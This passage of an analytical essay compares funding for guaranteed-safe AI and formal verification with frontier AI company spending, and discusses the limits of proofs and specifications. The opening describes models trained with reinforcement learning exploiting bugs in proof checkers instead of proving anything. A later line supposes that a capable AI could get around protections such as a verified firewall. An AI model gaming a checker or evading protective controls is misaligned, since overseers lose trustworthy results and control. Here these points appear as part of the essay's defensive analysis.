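The checker can also have faults. De Moura quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that "reinforcement learning is just so good at finding these backdoors" in proof assistants. A model rewarded for every accepted proof may learn to exploit a bug in the checker instead of proving anything. Lean guards against this with several independently written checkers, since an exploit that works on one is unlikely to work on all of them.

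Users may also believe that a proof covers more than it does. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reports six vulnerabilities in software from Cryspen, which specialises in formal verification. The two most serious were in an encryption library that Signal's code depends on. The series presents one side of a bitter dispute, and Cryspen has invited people to name a bug that its proofs should have caught. A flaw in unverified code does not make a proof wrong, but customers who buy from a verification company may not know which parts it verified.

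Will Wilson, who runs the software-testing company Antithesis, told Inc. Russia's source a similar story. He said his company spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and its own tests still found defects afterwards. Both Wilson and the companies that promise provably correct code have products to sell.

### Can AI replace proof engineers?

AI can already do much of the work of writing proofs. The remaining work is to decide which properties matter, model the environment, and judge whether the assumptions are reasonable. AI can help with these tasks too, but a proof checker can't catch its mistakes in them.

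According to Libnanews' *Signal*, the Signal proof's 6.5 million lines depend on about 26,000 lines of specification and machine description that users have to trust. Those lines are only 0.4% of the total, but almost three times the length of the whole seL4 kernel. One expert reviewing an assumed 300 lines a day would need about four months to get through them. DeepMind had experts check every specification, and its agents flagged a further 1% of the codebase for human review.

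June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who lead the verification company Proofcraft, warned that developers who let AI write their specifications may get a false sense of security, according to Inc. Russia. This seems right, and the problem grows as proofs become easier to produce, because more people without training in formal methods will use them.

Leading a large proof also means choosing good definitions and dividing up the work, and there is some evidence that AI can do part of this. On the Stacks Project, Axiom's agents found their own tasks and worked on them in parallel. Axiom at first needed an in-house Lean expert to teach the agents good taste, but its chief executive says they have since learned it. However, mathematicians had already spent two decades organising the Stacks Project, and most software has no comparable description of what it should do.

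The work that people still have to do limits how much AI can increase specialists' output. If specification and review take up a quarter of a project and AI makes everything else instant, the project becomes four times faster. The 200 or so people who could lead a large proof might then complete 30 to 70 proofs the size of seL4 each year, instead of 7 to 17. That would be a big improvement for operating systems and encryption. For an AI system that runs a power grid, modelling the grid and deciding what counts as safe could easily take three-quarters of the effort. Even instant proofs would then make the project only a third faster.

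## The sums side by side and what the gap means

Anthropic spends about 270 times as much on research compute as guaranteed-safe AI, narrowly defined, receives in total funding. The ratio falls to about 47 if the field includes companies that build proof-writing AI, and to roughly 12 if it includes all formal-methods research. The gap alone does not rule out success, because guaranteed-safe AI researchers can rent the models that frontier companies spent so much to develop. However, they cannot rent a trustworthy model of a power grid or a specification of what it means to run the grid safely.

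### The cases on one basis

Only ARIA's budget needs converting to dollars. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss* converts Anthropic's accounts at about 75p to the dollar, or $1.33 to the pound. ARIA's £59m over three and a half years is £16.9m a year, or $22.5m at that rate.

| Case | Yearly amount | Period | Purpose | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | $22.5m (£16.9m) | Mid-2024 to end of 2027 | Verification tools and verified software | Good as an average, poor for any single year |
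| LawZero, launch budget | $20m | Mid-2025 to end of 2026 | AI that estimates the risk of harm | Fair; a plan, not accounts |
| Atlas Computing, James Payor and Topos | $1.4m | Mostly 2024 to 2026 | Specifications and supporting mathematics | Fair |
| AI for Math Fund | $9m | First round, over two years | Mathematics | Fair; some grants may be shorter |
| Six proof-writing start-ups | $200m | $605m raised since September 2024, over three years | Commercial proof tools | Poor; the three years are a guess |
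| DARPA, HACMS | $17.6m | Fiscal years 2012 to 2017 | Protecting military vehicles | Good, but budgeted, not spent |
| Anthropic, research compute | $11.9bn | First half of 2026, doubled | Developing models | Fair; partly an outside estimate |
| Anthropic, staff | $6.8bn | Third quarter of 2026, times four | All employees | Good for the quarter; unaudited |
| Anthropic, total operating costs | $34.0bn | First half of 2026, doubled | Everything | Good; unaudited |
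| OpenAI, research and development | $19.2bn | 2025 | Compute, pay and other research costs | Good, though leaked |

Anthropic's total operating costs are its revenue plus its operating loss. Financial Express's *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* reports revenue of $16.29bn and an operating loss of $0.69bn for the first half of 2026. That makes $16.98bn in costs for the six months, or $34.0bn a year at the same rate.

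HACMS is in the table for scale, but it ended in 2017 and does not count towards the totals below. The C$300m that Canada and Germany promised LawZero is missing because nobody has said how many years it covers.

### Ratios for the three circles

ARIA, Atlas, Payor and Topos together receive $24m a year, and LawZero brings the total for the narrow circle to $44m. The middle circle adds $200m for the start-ups and $9m for the AI for Math Fund, for a total of $253m. This total excludes the in-house teams at Amazon, DeepMind and OpenAI, whose budgets are not public.

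Multiplying headcount by cost per person is the only workable way to estimate the wide circle's yearly funding. Between 3,000 and 6,000 specialists, at $173,000 to $250,000 each, would cost $0.5bn to $1.5bn a year. The table below uses $1bn. Each ratio is the company figure at the top of the column divided by the circle's yearly funding.

| Circle | Yearly money | Research compute ($11.9bn) | Staff ($6.8bn) | Total costs ($34.0bn) |
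|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, without LawZero | $24m | 500 | 280 | 1,400 |
| Narrow, with LawZero | $44m | 270 | 150 | 770 |
| Middle | $253m | 47 | 27 | 130 |
| Wide | About $1bn | 12 | 7 | 34 |

The ratio of 270 is the right one for comparing what society invests in guarantees for AI with what one company invests in better models. It understates the company's investment, because grants also pay for staff and the research compute figure excludes them. OpenAI's research and development figure includes both staff and compute, and dividing it by the same $44m gives about 440.

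The staff column is more useful for asking whether public programmes could compete for people. It probably understates the problem. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* explains that Anthropic had not yet recorded any cost for one large group of share awards, because they depend on the company going public. Had the sale gone through at the end of June 2026, Anthropic would have recorded $2.9bn of this at once. It expects to record another $23.7bn over an average of about 2.1 years. Spread evenly, the $23.7bn would add $11bn a year and take the narrow circle's staff ratio from 150 to about 410. (The true pattern will be less even, and older awards will run out.)

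Total costs measure only how big the company is. They include marketing and lawsuits, and in 2025 they included a $1.5bn settlement, enough to fund the narrow circle for 34 years.

The wide circle's ratio of 12 is relevant to recruitment. It could be anywhere from 8 to 24, and most of the money counted in it pays for work unrelated to AI safety.

The gap is much larger when only compute is compared. ARIA's eight cybersecurity projects will spend about £17.6m a year between them. A typical grant spends at most 40% on compute, which would be £7m ($9.4m) a year. Anthropic's research compute costs nearly 1,300 times as much. This is the relevant ratio for judging who can run bigger experiments.

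All these ratios also depend on which company is chosen. Epoch AI breaks down the costs of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish detailed accounts when they sold shares in January 2026. MiniMax spent $142m on research compute in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai spent $183m in six months. At yearly rates, those sums are about four and eight times the narrow circle's $44m. Spending on guaranteed-safe AI research is therefore tiny compared with Anthropic's, but much closer to that of a smaller AI company.

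The date matters nearly as much. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent on research compute at an annual rate of about $2.4bn, which is 55 times $44m, and a year later the multiple was 270.

### Who decides, how fast, and for what

On both sides, a few people decide where the money goes. Four people at ARIA agreed to drop the £18m machine-learning organisation, and Tallinn and Moskovitz account for much of the philanthropy. At Anthropic, seven co-founders will control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters after the share sale, while a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects most of the board. thezvi thinks the trust looks like a sound governance body but not an AI safety body, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. DARPA's managers have less freedom because they must request money every year and may not get what they ask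 for.

The small programmes can stop work quickly but are slow to start it. ARIA's staff cancelled the machine-learning organisation after just a conversation and a follow-up call with the chief executive, but the cybersecurity teams were not due to begin until nine months after the announcement. Anthropic can raise far more money, and expected about $84.6bn after fees from its share sale and a private placement, according to Observer. But it cannot spend all of that on research at once, because it buys most of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead and pays more for anything it needs sooner.

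The results of publicly funded research are not always open. ARIA will release its toolkit as open source, but according to Ammann, it would have required the machine-learning organisation to have a process for reviewing every decision to publish a paper, sell a licence or release model weights. DARPA publishes tools but has good reasons not to disclose weaknesses in military systems. Anthropic sells access to its models and limits the most sensitive versions to organisations it has vetted.

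The biggest difference is in what counts as success. DARPA could point to a helicopter that its red team failed to hack, and ARIA hopes to show that verified software can be cheap. Anthropic's legal purpose includes the long-term benefit of humanity, but investors will mostly judge it on the revenue it reports every quarter. It is much harder to put a figure on an attack that was prevented by proving software secure, so a programme can do its job well and still have little to show the people who decide its next budget.

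### Does the gap make guaranteed-safe AI uncompetitive?

The best reason to think so is how fast frontier AI develops. ARIA opened its call for the machine-learning organisation in April 2025 and expected its software platform to be finished 28 or 29 months later. Anthropic's research compute grew fivefold in roughly the first year of that period. A small programme that fixes its plans in advance can easily spend two years preparing for models that are obsolete when it finishes.

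Frontier development also increasingly pays for itself. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Success with one model therefore helps to finance the next, whereas a grant does not grow when the research goes well. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) describes a quarter in which this cycle slowed. But even a company growing slowly from $17bn of revenue a quarter has far more to reinvest than any programme in the narrow circle.

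Customers may also not want verified programs for every task. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of Hypothesis, a popular software-testing library, supports using AI to write verified programs but expects them to do worse than machine learning at the tasks it does best. Companies would keep using machine learning for those tasks, and someone would still have to deal with the risks.

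This seems right about any plan to replace general-purpose AI with verified software. It is much less convincing as an argument against using general-purpose AI to produce verified software, because then every improvement at a frontier company also helps the verification team. The team benefits from $11.9bn a year of research for the price of using the model. That price has been falling. Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5.

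Renting works only while the supplier is willing. Anthropic offers its Mythos 5.2 model only to vetted organisations, and says customers want more compute than it has. About 250 customers each brought it at least $10m in revenue in the year to September 2026. One of ARIA's teams might spend $1.7m a year on compute, so it would have little bargaining power if capacity ran short or prices rose.

Another reply is that proofs can be reused. If a $3m proof covers a kernel that runs on a million devices, it costs $3 per device, and it costs nothing more if another million devices use the same kernel. A small budget can therefore do a lot of good, because the benefit depends on how many people use the software, not on how much the programme spent.

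Proofs are hard to reuse when the thing they are about keeps changing. A company that replaces its AI model twice a year would need a new proof for each model, and a proof that took 12 months would be finished only after its model had been replaced. World models of particular places are also hard to reuse. Most of a model of one country's electricity grid would have to change to describe another country's, although the same software could be used to build both.

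The best reply is that a guarantee may be needed only at a few critical points. In his interview with ARIA, Dalrymple suggested starting with a formally verified firewall for connections between power stations, water systems or air traffic control sites, many of which now run over the open internet instead of dedicated wires. The firewall would not have to be as intelligent as the AI attacking it. Similarly, chip designers already prove small parts correct and test the whole design by simulation.

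This approach works only if people know where the critical points are and those points can't be bypassed. A firewall does nothing against an attacker who persuades an employee to open a connection from inside. A very capable AI system could also get around the protections if it could build what it needs outside any protected infrastructure.

Because of this gap, a programme with $22.5m a year will not train a verified rival to Claude. It could still quite plausibly verify a firewall, even if Anthropic's budget doubles again.

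### Can anyone write the world model and the specification?

More money helps only if it can solve the remaining problems. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) gives two reasons to doubt that it can. Physics, chemistry and biology lack anything like complete sets of symbolic rules, so nobody can write the world model exactly. Even with complete rules, a verifier would need accurate data about the starting conditions, which is very hard to get for anything outside a computer.

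The computer scientist Steve Omohundro replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that physicists do have a complete theory of everyday events, made up of the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity, and that engineers have derived or tested simpler models for fluids, materials and machines. He also rejected the old objection that no method can verify every possible program, saying that developers only need to verify their own programs and can design them to be easy to verify.

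Another commenter doubted that anyone who knew only quantum field theory could predict how water freezes under pressure. In practice, scientists use different approximations for different problems and choose them by looking at experiments. Someone else replied that the theory would give the right freezing point on an impossibly powerful computer, but roughly estimated that real supercomputers can simulate only about two of the particles that make up atomic nuclei. An oxygen nucleus has 16. The person who replied still said they probably agreed with the doubts about formal verification.

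The argument about fundamental physics matters less than it seems to. The water tank proof at the start of this comparison needed only the fact that users draw between 2 and 5 litres a minute, which nobody had to derive from particle physics. Where a world model cannot be exact, Dalrymple and colleagues allow it to overestimate the range of possible outcomes, much as engineers build a bridge stronger than their calculations require.

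Such margins can be expensive, though. If the model has to allow for a draw of up to 20 litres a minute in case someone connects a fire hose, the 10-litre pump is too small, and no policy can keep the tank safe. The owner has to buy a larger pump or accept a weaker guarantee. In a power grid, wide margins would mean leaving capacity idle. The technical objection then becomes an economic one, because a less careful rival could run the same grid more cheaply.

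Dickson's objection is harder to answer when the specification has to cover harm to other people's systems. One commenter imagines a program whose harmless-looking requests happen to trigger an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet. A programmer can prove that the program does what it should, but proving that it never harms another system would require a description of every system it might contact, including the bugs nobody has found.

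Proving safety is even harder in biology. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* criticises a proposal by Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark to make DNA-synthesis machines prove that each sequence they produce is safe for humans. It describes this as asking for something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A machine could prove that a sequence is not on a list of known dangers, which would be useful, but that proof would not cover dangers that scientists have not discovered.

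The same talk includes two objections to proofs about the AI models themselves. Even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Tools that treat those parameters as real numbers can also prove statements that are false on an actual computer. For example, x + 1 is always greater than x for real numbers, but in standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 10,000,000,000,000,000 gives the same number back.

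In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes extracting a program from the network and verifying that instead of the network itself. His group trained a network to add numbers, used an automatic method to turn what it had learned into a Python program, and proved with the verifier Dafny that the program adds any two numbers correctly. He calls this a toy example, and the team planned to try a wider range of algorithms. The approach suits skills that a short program can perform, but it is much less clear that such a program exists for giving medical advice or recognising a pedestrian.

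Two years of progress have settled part of this dispute. Omohundro relayed a prediction that AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and he expected this to make many safety applications possible. The prediction about proofs has held up well, as the work on Signal and Lean shows. But easier proofs have so far led to verified encryption and compilers, and to few trustworthy models of the physical world. Dickson's objection still stands because it was mostly about such models.

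### How much new money could the field use?

The answer depends on what the money has to buy. For proof work, the main limit is the number of experienced leaders. Suppose funders attracted 20 of the roughly 200 people able to lead a large proof, and each led a team of five, including themselves. ARIA's grants leave £450,000 per person per year after compute, so 100 people would cost £45m a year at that rate. If compute took 40% of the budget, the total would be £75m, or $100m.

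That is probably about the most the narrow circle could absorb within two or three years without mostly driving up salaries. Atlas Computing is too small to take much of it, so most would have to go to new teams or existing university groups. ARIA's cybersecurity call funded more projects than planned, which is a reason for some optimism.

LawZero mainly needs machine-learning researchers and computing power, so a shortage of proof engineers hardly affects it, and it could increase its spending much sooner than groups that rely on them. But it has to hire from the same pool as the frontier companies.

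A larger budget could also pay people to model more industries, extending work like HASH's on pharmaceutical supply chains to grids, hospitals or railways. This work is slow but, unlike the DNA proposal, doesn't depend on a scientific breakthrough. The DNA proposal needs advances in biology that more money for proof engineers would not produce.

An extra $100m a year would raise the narrow circle's funding to $144m and cut the ratio of Anthropic's research compute spending to that funding from 270 to 83. If Anthropic's spending then grew fivefold again, the ratio would exceed 400. More money could greatly expand guaranteed-safe AI research, but it would not close the gap, and funders who aim for a particular ratio will keep missing it. They would do better to ask which systems they want verified and what verifying them would cost.

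### A third of research budgets, or 1%

Bengio and colleagues called in *Science* in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety. A third of Anthropic's spending on research compute is about $4.0bn a year, or 90 times what the narrow circle receives. A third of OpenAI's research and development spending in 2025 would have been $6.4bn.

Nobody outside the companies can tell how close they are to this, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports a safety budget. Anthropic's public proposals have been about other things. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to improve their models more slowly, which would give verification researchers more time but no more money. The call by Bengio and colleagues was about safety in general, so companies could follow it by spending the whole third on testing and on training models to behave well.

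A much smaller share would be enough for guaranteed-safe AI. One per cent of Anthropic's research compute is $119m a year, more than five times ARIA's programme and nearly three times the whole narrow circle. It is also close to the roughly $100m the field could plausibly absorb.

A $119m gift from Anthropic would have to come partly as cash. A cybersecurity team that spends £200,000 on compute every eight weeks spends about £1.3m ($1.7m) a year. If the whole gift came as computing time, it would supply nearly 70 such teams, with 140 to 280 people in total. Only 50 to 150 people probably work full-time on guaranteed-safe AI today, so much of the computing time would go unused until someone paid for more staff.

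Anthropic could afford it. The company had $131.7bn in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, and its founders could approve the spending without outside shareholders' support. The main cost would be the compute, because customers already want more than Anthropic can supply. In the first half of 2026, each dollar spent on serving paying customers brought in about $6.80 of revenue. If Anthropic diverted $119m of compute from customers, it could lose about $800m in sales, assuming the lost sales were typical. Taking the compute from research instead would not reduce revenue at first, and would leave 99% of research compute untouched.

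Employees may be a better source of funding than the company. According to thezvi, Anthropic will give staff special votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, which suggests that the pledges are large. Once the shares trade publicly, some of the pledged shares could become grants fairly quickly. The donors would still have to choose provable safety over other causes, including other kinds of AI safety.

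Tegmark argues instead that selling artificial general intelligence without a quantitative bound on its risks should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without one. Companies would then have to pay for the guarantees themselves before they could sell it, and a rival could not undercut them by skipping the work.

Drug regulators accept evidence from trials on a sample of patients and don't require proof that a drug is safe for everyone. If a law on AI accepted similar evidence, companies could comply through better testing and might never fund a proof. A law that demanded proof for general-purpose systems would amount to a ban, because nobody can currently supply it. Requiring proof first for narrow systems that people know how to specify, such as the software that controls a pump or a firewall, would avoid both problems but leave out the general-purpose models that worry Tegmark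 most.
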